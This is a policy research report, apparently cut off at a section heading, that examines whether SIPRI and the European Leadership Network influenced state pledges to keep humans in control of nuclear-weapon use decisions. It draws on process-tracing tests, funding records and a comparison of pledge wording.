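# Did SIPRI and the European Leadership Network influence state pledges of human control over nuclear weapons?

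## What the pledges promise and how influence can be tested

A human-control pledge is a public statement by a state that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments began making these pledges in 2022, as their armed forces were using artificial intelligence (AI) more widely. Seven of the nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons have now made one in some form. During the same years, two European institutes, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN), studied how AI could affect nuclear risk and urged governments to commit to human control. Much of what governments promised resembles what the institutes asked for. It is harder to establish whether governments made the promises because the institutes asked, partly because it is difficult to decide what would count as evidence.

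### The pledges in order

Groups of states made several of the pledges. The P5 are the five countries that the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The P3 are France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The NPT's members hold a conference to review the treaty roughly every five years, and some governments have published their pledges there. Except for its last entry, the list below follows the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

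- June 2022: the United Kingdom promises human political control of its nuclear weapons in its defence AI strategy.
- August 2022: the P3 make a joint pledge in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference.
- October 2022: the United States repeats the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review.
- 2024: states at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) endorse a "Blueprint for Action" that contains the P3 wording.
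- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- November 2025: China calls for human control of weapon systems in a white paper on arms control.
- February 2026: India makes its pledge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.
- 2026: the United States, Russia and France restate their positions in national reports to the NPT Review Conference.
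- October 2026: India repeats its pledge in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Pakistan supported the principle in its reply to a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The association lists nothing from Israel or North Korea.

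Two events of late 2026 come close to being pledges. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But the agreement concerned military decisions in general, and neither government put it in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control (Associated Press, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so their call is a demand on other states. All nine nuclear-armed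 states stayed away from the conference.

### Control over the decision, and over what informs it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to warn of attack, order the use of its nuclear forces and control them. It has three stages. In warning and assessment, satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, and analysts judge whether the signs are real and what is coming. In the decision, a head of state or another authorised leader chooses how to respond, often within minutes. In execution, staff encode and transmit the order, and crews check that it is genuine and carry it out.

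AI could be used at any of these stages, and the pledges differ in how many they cover. In 2022 the P3 promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers the whole chain. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, as did India. The US Congress, in its defence legislation for fiscal year 2025, required "positive human actions" in the execution of the president's decisions.

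Suppose a country let software classify radar returns, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a single response to its president, who then had six minutes to approve or refuse it. This would satisfy a pledge of human control over the decision, because a human decided, but it would probably break a pledge that also covered the steps informing the decision, because no human had checked the software's assessment of the attack. Commenting on the Shenzhen agreement, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA of a similar danger. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

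Even the wider wording leaves much undefined, including the word "critical", which the P3 did not define. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on how states may use AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The common shorthand, "human in the loop", has a fairly exact meaning, which the US Department of Defense adopted for weapon systems in 2012. It means that the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human "on the loop" can step in to stop a system that would otherwise proceed. But "human in the loop" describes the moment of firing and does not settle how much of the warning a machine may produce.

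These differences also help test for influence, because outsiders could look for cases where a government changed its wording after an institute had argued for the change.

### The two institutes

According to SIPRI's own account of its history, the Swedish Parliament decided in 1966 to create the institute, and the Swedish government adopted its statutes and pays it an annual grant. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports a core grant of SEK 28.4 million, about a quarter of its operating income of SEK 112.6 million, and SEK 78.9 million from external projects. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs announced a further SEK 14 million for that year in *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). The donors SIPRI listed for 2023 included the Swiss foreign ministry, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the US Agency for International Development and Taiwan's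 defence ministry.

SIPRI's activities in 2025 give a fair idea of how it reaches officials. It published reports on AI and nuclear weapons and held workshops on the subject in June and September. Its staff led side events, which are talks held alongside official conferences, at an NPT preparatory meeting in April and at the First Committee in October. They also trained diplomats and briefed officials and bodies such as the European Union and NATO on topics that included risks at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI can sometimes point to a definite result. For example, the UN drew heavily on its data for a report on military spending in September 2025. But SIPRI runs closed-door meetings and says a large share of its work "happens beyond public view", which makes the effects of that work hard to trace.

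The ELN is smaller than SIPRI and more personal in its methods. It was founded in 2011, initially inspired by President Barack Obama's 2009 call in Prague for nuclear disarmament, and is a charity under English law. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, chairs it. By its own description, its experts in London and Berlin work alongside a network of more than 450 past, present and future European leaders. It has also counted 38 former foreign ministers and 27 former defence ministers among its members. *Our Network Structure* lists four networks, the largest of which is the Senior Network of political, military, diplomatic, civil society and business leaders. Like SIPRI, the ELN publishes reports and holds events, but it can also rely on former ministers who know their successors, and their conversations seldom leave a public record.

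The Charity Commission's register entry *European Leadership Network* lists the network's income for the year to February 2025 as £1.27 million, including £386,096 (about 30 per cent) from three government grants. The network's *Current Funders* lists the British, German and Norwegian foreign ministries alongside private foundations, and names NATO, the UK Cabinet Office and the US State Department's arms control bureau as past funders. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave the network $1.83 million in five grants between 2018 and 2022.

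Governments that made pledges have also funded one of the institutes that urged those pledges. A ministry may fund research to help it decide its position, or to gain support for a position it already holds.

### Influence and its rivals

This report distinguishes three relations between research and a pledge. Influence means that the pledge, its timing or its wording would have been different without the research. Parallel advocacy means that the institutes urged what states then did, but the states would have done the same without them. Reverse influence means that a government shaped, commissioned or paid for the research on the basis of a position it already held.

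Influence in this sense is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the research. According to an article for On Think Tanks, a website about policy research institutes, attempts to measure influence hardly ever consider this, and anyone could have done the work eventually. The objection is strong here because the institutes were far from the only organisations working on the issue. In January 2021, for example, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

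The definition is also narrower than some the institutes' funders would accept. The Hewlett Foundation, which has supported the ELN, separates instrumental influence, where research changes a particular policy, from conceptual influence, where it changes how officials understand a problem. It regards instrumental influence as the hardest to achieve and measure. Research that taught diplomats to worry about AI in early-warning systems would have had conceptual influence even if no pledge changed. Under the definition used here, it counts as influence on the pledges only if the new understanding affected a pledge's text or date.

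Donald Abelson, a Canadian political scientist, found that think tanks have less influence than their news coverage suggests, although their directors rate that influence highly, according to Western News, his university's newspaper. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, Abelson reports that the head of one Canadian think tank told him measuring its impact on public policy was "virtually impossible". *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (Clark, 2013) describes quantitative metrics, qualitative assessments and expert rankings, each with its limits, and offers an index of public profile. SIPRI would do very well on such an index, since it featured in more than 79,000 news articles in 2025, but that coverage does not show whether SIPRI led any diplomat to change a sentence about nuclear weapons.

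### Five tests

Political scientists study single cases like this one through process tracing, the systematic examination of evidence that can tell one explanation from another. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts its tests by whether a true explanation must pass them and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, while passing only keeps it possible. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, though Collier notes that single tests of this strength are rare in social science.

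Five tests suit the pledges. The sorting in the table follows Collier's categories as far as they fit.

| Test | Kind | If the case passes | If the case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: the research reached officials before they settled the text | Hoop | Influence stays possible | Influence on that pledge is ruled out |
| Matching wording: the pledge shares a phrase with the research | Straw in the wind | Influence becomes a little more likely | Influence becomes a little less likely |
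| Documented channel: records connect the research to the people who wrote the pledge | Stronger than a straw, weaker than a hoop | A route existed, but ideas may have travelled along it either way | Influence becomes less likely, though unrecorded contact remains possible |
| Official acknowledgement: an official credits the research with changing the pledge | Smoking gun | Influence has strong support | Influence becomes slightly less likely |
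| Rival explanation: no other cause would have been enough to produce the pledge | Hoop, for the claim that the pledge needed the research | Influence becomes much more likely | Parallel advocacy explains the pledge, though timing or wording may still owe something to the research |

Publication dates can mislead when testing whether a report influenced a pledge. Officials may hear an argument at a workshop long before the report appears, so a pledge published before the report may still reflect its influence. They may also settle a text months before publishing it, so a report that appears before the pledge may still have come too late to affect it. People also tend to infer too much from timing. At the December 2026 conference on the prohibition treaty, Melissa Parke, president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the meeting had influenced the nuclear powers.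 According to the Los Angeles Times, she pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before and that France had just widened its law on compensation for test victims. The dates are consistent with her claim, but they are equally consistent with both measures having already been under way for domestic reasons.

A matching phrase is stronger evidence of influence when the phrase is rare. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which the police find a surgical knife on a dead horse trainer. If such a knife is exceptionally unusual, it proves that the trainer meant to harm the horse. If it is only somewhat unusual, it is a "straw in the wind", or weak evidence. "Human in the loop" is a common phrase. The Pentagon had a definition in the same terms ten years before the first pledge, so British or American officials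 did not need a think tank to find it. An odd turn of phrase or a peculiar list of exceptions would be much stronger evidence.

Documented contact between researchers and officials does not show who influenced whom. A foreign ministry grant, a list of workshop participants or a briefing in a minister's diary shows that people were in contact, but the records must also show who held the idea first. Acknowledgements need similar care, because officials thank their hosts out of politeness. The strongest evidence is a statement from someone in a position to know that the research changed something.

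Rival explanations are sometimes compatible, as Collier warns in a 2019 addendum that draws on work by Sherry Zaks. A ministry might decide on a pledge for its own reasons, pay an institute to study the subject, and then borrow a sentence from the study. Reverse influence would explain the research, parallel advocacy would explain why the pledge exists, and the institute's influence would explain one piece of the pledge's wording.

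### A worked example with invented numbers

Later work on process tracing, which Collier's addendum also recommends, treats the strength of a test as a matter of degree and calculates with it. The tool is Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there was influence ÷ probability of the evidence if there was none)

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that, before considering the evidence, there is a 50 per cent chance that an institute influenced a pledge. A phrase in the pledge matches one in the institute's report. Such a match would occur 60 per cent of the time with influence and 50 per cent of the time without it, because the phrase is common in the field. Officials would publicly credit the institute in 20 per cent of cases with influence, and wrongly credit it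 in 1 per cent of cases without.

| Evidence | Probability under influence | Probability without influence | Chance of influence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrase | 60% | 50% | about 55% |
| Official acknowledgement | 20% | 1% | about 95% |
| No acknowledgement | 80% | 99% | about 45% |
| Matching phrase, but no acknowledgement | 48% | 49.5% | about 49% |

The matching phrase multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.2, while an acknowledgement multiplies them by 20. The absence of an acknowledgement multiplies them by 0.8, a small reduction because most influenced governments in the example would not have acknowledged the influence anyway. The last row assumes that the matching phrase and the missing acknowledgement are independent, in which case they nearly cancel out. For a typical pledge with familiar wording and no footnotes, this evidence would barely change a careful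 investigator's estimate.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who initially gave influence a 10 per cent chance would put it at about 12 per cent after seeing the matching phrase and 69 per cent after seeing the acknowledgement.

The example is most useful for interpreting official silence, which is usual in government papers on nuclear weapons. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for evaluators of British higher education, uses an illustration from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. A person who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because a coin would be easy to feel. Official silence would work the same way if officials acknowledged outside research 80 per cent of the time when it had influenced them. It would then cut the chance of influence in the example from 50 per cent to about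 17 per cent. Nothing suggests that the drafters of treaty papers and posture reviews acknowledge research that often, so their silence is weak evidence against influence. It isn't evidence for influence either, and an institute can't claim success on the ground that governments never mention their advisers. Better evidence would have to come from drafts, lists of participants and the drafters' recollections. A second article for On Think Tanks, which reviews tools for assessing policy influence, concludes that researchers across the field have enough methods but too little data.

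## Research and official policy before the pledges, up to 2021

The United States, Britain and France already left nuclear launch decisions to humans, so no institute could have persuaded them to do so. Research could still have influenced whether they said this publicly, when, and in what words. How much influence it could have had depends on what their rules covered before 2022 and how much they had said about AI.

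### Existing rules on who can order a launch

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quotes the rule in the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* that a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States". In Britain only the prime minister can authorise their use, and in France only the president. The three countries could therefore describe their joint pledge of August 2022 as "long-standing policy".

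These rules covered less than the P3 pledge. They specified who makes the decision, but not how far software could be used to assess an attack beforehand or pass on the order afterwards. They were not written with machine learning in mind.

Governments had said more about autonomy in conventional weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems required designers to ensure that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. The British AI strategy of June 2022 made a similar promise about nuclear weapons, saying that human political control of them would be "maintained at all times".

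SIPRI's researchers looked for official statements on AI in nuclear forces from eight nuclear-armed states, all except Israel. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, June 2020) found that even the states with the most developed plans for military AI had published little about how they would or would not use it in nuclear weapon systems. The researchers had to infer from what governments said about autonomous conventional weapons that they wanted humans to keep some meaningful control over a launch. A public promise two years later therefore added an explicit statement of what had only been inferred, even where the underlying rule was old.

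### "Human control" in the Geneva talks

The phrase "human control" became common in diplomacy through talks on autonomous weapons. Since 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms, have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Their task includes examining whether new measures are needed to keep an appropriate degree of human control over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, had called for "meaningful human control" over attacks since 2013, and many governments and researchers adopted the phrase.

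The talks never settled what the phrase meant. In 2019 government experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The United States generally preferred "human judgment", the term in its own directive, to "human control". Its acceptance of "control" in 2022 was therefore a small change of vocabulary, but a British minister had used the word for years, so it could easily have entered a joint text with Britain.

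In June 2020, alongside its nuclear report, SIPRI published a study with the International Committee of the Red Cross on the practical elements of human control over autonomous weapons. Vincent Boulanin, lead author of the nuclear report, specialised in autonomy in weapon systems, and he and his colleagues wrote of "meaningful human control" over a nuclear launch, an expression that diplomats already knew from the Geneva talks. Officials who later wrote "human control" into a pledge could have taken it from SIPRI, but they could as easily have taken it from those talks.

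### SIPRI's project of 2018 to 2020

American researchers studied AI and nuclear war before SIPRI did. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long-standing ties to the Pentagon, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018 after workshops with specialists. One of their main concerns was that AI could help a state track its opponent's missiles and submarines. An opponent that doubted its forces would survive a first strike might feel pressure to use them early.

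SIPRI's two-year project ended with the June 2020 report. Its subject was strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first even in a crisis. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private American foundation, paid for it. The researchers held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and one in New York for participants from all the regions. They also thanked experts who attended events in Geneva and Seoul. Before the final report, they published three volumes of essays. The first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), collected the views of 14 experts from Europe and North America.

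The project's participants and authors came from 18 countries and Taiwan, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. It is less clear whether they included serving officials. Boulanin and colleagues described those who attended as AI experts, scholars and "practitioners" who worked on arms control, nuclear strategy and regional security. A practitioner could be a serving diplomat, a retired officer or an adviser, and the report gives the participants' countries but not their names.

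The workshop organizers gave their own workshops as an example of track 2 dialogue, which takes place among academics and researchers, as distinct from track 1.5 dialogue, which includes government practitioners. This suggests that officials had no formal part. The organizers thought experts should first raise awareness in track 2 meetings, then officials should join them in track 1.5 meetings to turn the results into policy ideas, and finally governments should negotiate measures among themselves. By this account, the workshops belonged to the stage furthest from a government text. The documented route from the project to governments is therefore weak, though officials could have attended in a private capacity or read the report.

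The discussions shaped the report's cautious tone. Participants doubted, for example, that a state would launch a preventive strike only because an algorithm predicted an enemy attack. A Russian expert pointed out that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so a system would have to learn the signs of a coming strike from simulations rather than real cases. Others thought leaders would look for confirmation from human intelligence or wait until sensors detected missiles in flight.

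### What SIPRI's report recommended

The fifth chapter of the June 2020 report, on ways to reduce the risks, begins with past errors. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that an early-warning system's report of incoming missiles was false. The chapter concludes that humans should stay in the loop and that early-warning systems should remain separate from the systems that launch weapons, with humans as the link between them. It adds that a human presence is not enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in attacks on friendly forces although humans were supervising it. The chapter argues that operators also need training, and displays that let them understand what a system is doing.

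The idea of human control over a launch appears in five places in the last two chapters and has a different status in each.

| Where it appears | What the authors wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from past errors | "only humans can authorize a nuclear weapon launch" | An organisational measure for nuclear forces, with no mention of a public statement |
| Transparency measures | A state "could also guarantee that nuclear launch decisions are not fully automated" | An option for a nuclear-armed state, alongside publishing information on its plans |
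| Arms control agreements | An "obligation to maintain meaningful human control of the nuclear launch decision" | An example of what states could agree together |
| Chart of possible measures | A commitment to "maintain human control over nuclear launch decision" | One of 19 entries |
| Final recommendations | States could agree that fully automated nuclear command and control is "unacceptable" | An agreement that the authors thought "not impossible to imagine" |

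The chart includes a human-control pledge in nearly the form that governments later used, but Boulanin and colleagues offered it as one option among many. Their recommendations, addressed to experts and officials who work on arms control and nuclear risk, had four aims: raising awareness, increasing transparency, solving shared problems together, and agreeing on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. Under the last aim, they singled out three safeguards: thorough testing of AI systems, more than one type of sensor for early warning, and trained people to check the sensor data. The recommendations did not plainly ask governments to announce that humans control nuclear weapons.

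SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, had the same emphasis. SIPRI told journalists that transparency and confidence-building measures would help reduce the risk, and that nuclear-armed states could agree on "concrete limits" to AI in their nuclear forces. The press release did not mention a pledge.

The authors were also hesitant about formal agreements. Workshop participants generally thought it was too early for a new arms control instrument because the discussion had barely begun. All of them were uncomfortable with full automation of nuclear command and control, for moral reasons and because it would greatly increase the risk of accidental escalation, so the authors thought a ban was possible. They thought it would be difficult to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code to confirm that a command system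 had no automatic mode, and a nuclear-armed state was unlikely to let them. They suggested that a ban on automated launch might have to do without a verification system, as the treaty banning biological weapons does.

They came close to anticipating the form the pledges took. They noted that a political declaration could set a norm without a treaty, and that a government could adopt a unilateral measure quickly, although other states might not follow and a later government could easily reverse it. They were less close on the forum. They considered the NPT review cycle too crowded, and its diplomats too short of technical expertise, for detailed discussion. They thought the First Committee was the only UN forum suitable for constructive talks and possibly a concrete result, but the P3 made their promise at the NPT Review Conference.

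SIPRI does not claim in its press release or on its web page for the report that the project changed any government's policy. This is weak evidence about the project's influence, because SIPRI issued the release at the same time as the report, and the page describes only the report's aims, contents and authors.

### The European Leadership Network's workshops

The ELN began its project on nuclear weapons and new technology in 2020, and set out to influence governments more directly than SIPRI had. According to the ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies*, the project would "develop, test-drive, propose and promote" policies, using the network's contacts to reach current decision-makers. Its funders were the German foreign ministry, the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is linked to Germany's Green party. Carnegie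 also funded SIPRI's work on the subject.

In a pilot workshop held by video on 15 January 2021, participants imagined advising a nuclear-armed democracy that an autocratic nuclear power had attacked. In one version, an unknown group causes a satellite collision, both sides launch autonomous drones to replace the lost sensors, and malware corrupts the AI that sorts information for the leaders. When they try to talk to the enemy, they face several convincing fake versions of its leadership. The exercise concerned the quality of the information decision-makers receive, which simply promising that a human will decide would not improve.

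Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021) reported the results that March in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*. They called the human-in-the-loop principle the "ultimate safety standard" for any future crisis, and argued that a human had to remain in the decision process because governments were unlikely to give up the technologies. They also asked whether leaders who adopted such technologies but kept the decision for themselves might have only an illusion of control. Their proposals included a more resilient communications system between leaders and possible new rules on emerging technologies, but they did not ask any state to make a pledge.

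According to the paper, the discussion drew on former nuclear decision-makers and current officials, but the nine people on its list of decision-makers were all former officials or staff of research institutes. They included John Gower, who had held a senior post for nuclear, chemical and biological matters in the British defence ministry, and Franklin Miller, who had chaired NATO's nuclear policy committee. The network could have reached British and American officials through such participants, but the list does not show that anyone passed on a proposal.

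The ELN's clearest statement came from a larger workshop on 22 and 23 March 2021, held with the German foreign ministry, which funded it. The workshop drew 78 people on the first day and 69 on the second. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021), the workshop summary, reported that participants unanimously agreed that losing human control in nuclear decision-making could be disastrous. Its second policy takeaway was "Human control in decisions must be maintained". The ELN listed this among six recommendations when it published the summary on 17 June 2021.

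Asking states to maintain human control, which assumes they already have it, is different from asking them to promise it. Mishra and colleagues reported that some participants went further and argued that nuclear-weapon states had an interest in agreements to shield nuclear decisions from AI. They also recorded a worry that humans might become unable to keep up with the flow of information. Their first takeaway was that the P5 should discuss their nuclear postures ahead of the NPT Review Conference. This made the ELN's choice of audience and occasion closer to the eventual pledge than SIPRI's had been, although Mishra and colleagues did not suggest that the P5 use the conference to announce a commitment to human control.

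Later ELN work moved no closer to a pledge. In September 2021 the network brought together younger experts, again with German government funding. Their proposals, in *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (European Leadership Network, 2021), included clarifying intentions, keeping lines of communication open and training a more diverse group of decision-makers. In February 2022 the network published *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, by three researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022) urged governments to test how well systems that rely on new technology perform, and saw such efforts as a basis for political commitments or binding agreements. Their published recommendations do not specify a commitment to human control.

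The February study is also the best early example of how governments could have influenced the research. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, as the study's sponsor. One of the governments that pledged human control in August had therefore paid for research that the ELN published six months earlier. The US State Department later sponsored the project behind the ELN's 2023 study, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023). This sponsorship does not prove that American officials dictated any conclusion, but showing that the research influenced them becomes harder. German funding is less of a problem because Germany has no nuclear weapons and made no such pledge.

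### The American commission

The published recommendations closest to the later pledges came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up to advise on keeping an American advantage in AI. The commission was not an arms control body, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It released a draft of its final report in January 2021 and was due to deliver the final version to Congress and the White House on 1 March.

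The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It proposed doing this in the next Nuclear Posture Review and urged Washington to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements. Neither SIPRI nor the European Leadership Network had been as specific about which states should make which pledges, and where.

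The commissioners' argument used the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but abandon it because neither trusts the other. A state might automate part of its launch system if it feared that a rival was doing the same. It would have less reason to take that risk if each had some confidence that the other kept humans in charge. The commissioners thought promises to keep humans in charge could be stabilising even though nobody could verify them. They conceded in a footnote that a political agreement was unlikely to address other reasons for delegating launch authority, such as a government trusting machines more than its own officers to carry out an order.

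The proposed promise covered only the authorisation of nuclear use. The commissioners wrote that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. Their wording would therefore have allowed the software in the earlier example of the six-minute decision.

The summary of the commission's chapter has eight footnotes, which refer to the UN, the Pentagon, the State Department and the commission's own work, among other things, but not to SIPRI or the ELN. This is only weak evidence that the institutes had no part in the idea, because the full chapter has more notes. One footnote shows an interest in unofficial diplomacy, mentioning that Chinese experts had taken part in several track 2 dialogues with Americans on the safety of military AI.

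The evidence for an American source is better. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, described a meeting on 24 November 2020 between commission representatives and experts whom the Arms Control Association had brought together. The experts insisted on human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also asked for automated "tripwires" in command systems to block escalation without human approval, and for talks with Russia and China about the dangers. Klare wrote that the commission's final report incorporated all of these recommendations "in one form or another".

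Klare's account gives a date, a meeting and a list of requests, which is more detail than exists for either European institute in this period. Two of the requests, human control and talks with both rivals, appear among the commission's recommendations. The tripwires do not appear in the summary of those recommendations. But Klare was writing in the association's own magazine, and an advocate's report of success is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement from a commissioner. The commissioners presented human control as existing policy that Americans widely accepted, so they may have needed little persuading.

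The Arms Control Association was also a partner of the ELN and led the arms control part of its project, so it could have linked the ELN and the commission indirectly. However, the November meeting took place seven weeks before the ELN's pilot workshop, and the commission had released its draft before the workshop met. If the ELN's published work and the commission's recommendation are connected, the ideas more likely passed from the Americans to the ELN.

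### Timing and wording

The first pledge, in the British strategy of June 2022, came 24 months after SIPRI's report, 15 months after the commission's final report and 12 months after the ELN's June summary. British or American officials therefore had time to read all three before the pledges. The rule that a human makes the decision was in place long before these publications, so they could not have led to it, but they could have influenced the decision to publish it, extend it or word it in a certain way.

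The phrase "human control" does little to distinguish the candidates, because Lord Astor and the Geneva diplomats had used it years earlier. Comparing how much of the process each text covered is more useful.

| Text | Control over | Public promise requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues, June 2020 | The launch decision; in a separate measure, the interpretation of warning data | As one option |
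| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | The authorisation of nuclear use | Yes, in the next Nuclear Posture Review |
| Mishra and colleagues, June 2021 | Nuclear decision-making | No, though some participants wanted agreements |
| P3 working paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | This is the promise itself |

The commission's proposal is closer to the P3 text in form, since it called for a public statement by the United States and similar ones from other states. SIPRI's proposal is closer in scope, because it called for humans to be the final interpreters of warning data as well as the only people who could authorise a launch. This is a small point in SIPRI's favour, but the idea was not new. Petrov had interpreted warning data in 1983, and armed forces had their own reasons to want a person to check an alarm before a president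 acted on it.

The P3 text pairs "informing" with "executing", which is its most distinctive feature. If either institute had used that pairing first, the match would be much better evidence of influence than the shared phrase "human control". The pairing does not appear in SIPRI's recommendations, the ELN's six recommendations or the commission's proposal.

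## The statements of 2022

Governments issued four texts in 2022 that bear on human control of nuclear weapons. The P5 leaders made a joint statement in January, Britain published its defence AI strategy in June, the P3 submitted a paper to the NPT Review Conference in July, and the United States released its Nuclear Posture Review in October. Only the last three contain a pledge of human control. The P3 paper matters most here because three governments had to agree on its wording and other states later adopted it.

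### The P5 statement of January

On 3 January 2022 the P5 leaders issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in 1985. The leaders did not mention AI, automation or human control. They came closest when they promised to maintain and strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise while leaving a launch decision to software, as long as its leaders had authorised the software to act.

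The statement is therefore not a human-control pledge, although it sometimes appears in lists of them. The Arms Control Association omits it from its list. Counting it as one would also give the wrong date for two of the five powers, since China first affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024 and Russia's statements came later.

The January statement shows how easily a think tank's advice can look like influence. In October 2021 the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank on nuclear policy, held a discussion with British officials and independent experts. According to Cervasio's (2022) report of the meeting, participants discussed whether Britain should press the P5 to reaffirm the Reagan–Gorbachev line. The P5 did so less than three months later. But one participant asked how sincere Russia and China were in publicly advocating the same line,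 so two of the five governments already supported it, at least in public.

The ELN was also involved, but only after the statement was issued. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (2022) welcomed it on 7 January and called its central principle fundamental to reducing the threat of nuclear war. The Munich Security Conference's *Leadership Group Supports Joint Statement of P5* lists the ELN among the group's members, alongside the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Russian International Affairs Council. This support is not evidence that the ELN helped write the statement.

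### The British strategy of June

The UK Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy on 15 June, with a short section on AI, "strategic systems" and deterrence. The ministry thought AI could make a nuclear crisis worse, for example by encouraging escalation at machine speed, but could also make one less likely, because better modelling might reduce the risk of miscalculation. It promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

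The promise allows AI in nuclear forces and limits only who controls the weapons. "Political" refers to the prime minister rather than the staff who process warnings. "At all times" covers peacetime and crises, but the ministry did not say how far software could shape what the prime minister sees before deciding. On a narrow reading, a prime minister who approved the only option a machine recommended would still have political control.

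The request to other states fits the rest of the strategy. In its section on responsible military AI, the ministry said it had set out its own approach and encouraged other nations to do the same, because public declarations helped "understanding, scrutiny and dialogue". It also planned to develop codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures with its allies. Because it was asking every country to explain its use of military AI, the ministry had a reason to include nuclear weapons even without separate advice from a research institute.

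The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which is part of the British government, was publicly credited with work on the strategy's companion policy. In *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the unit said it had developed the policy's ethical principles in partnership with the ministry. That credit does not cover the nuclear sentence, which appears in the strategy itself. The ministry later said in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that it was consulting technologists, ethicists, legal advisers and civil society about AI in weapons. That description is too general to show whether SIPRI or the ELN had any part in the strategy.

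Ideas also moved from government to the European Leadership Network. By November 2023, the network had used the strategy as a source for *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a review of British policy and debate.

### The P3 paper of July

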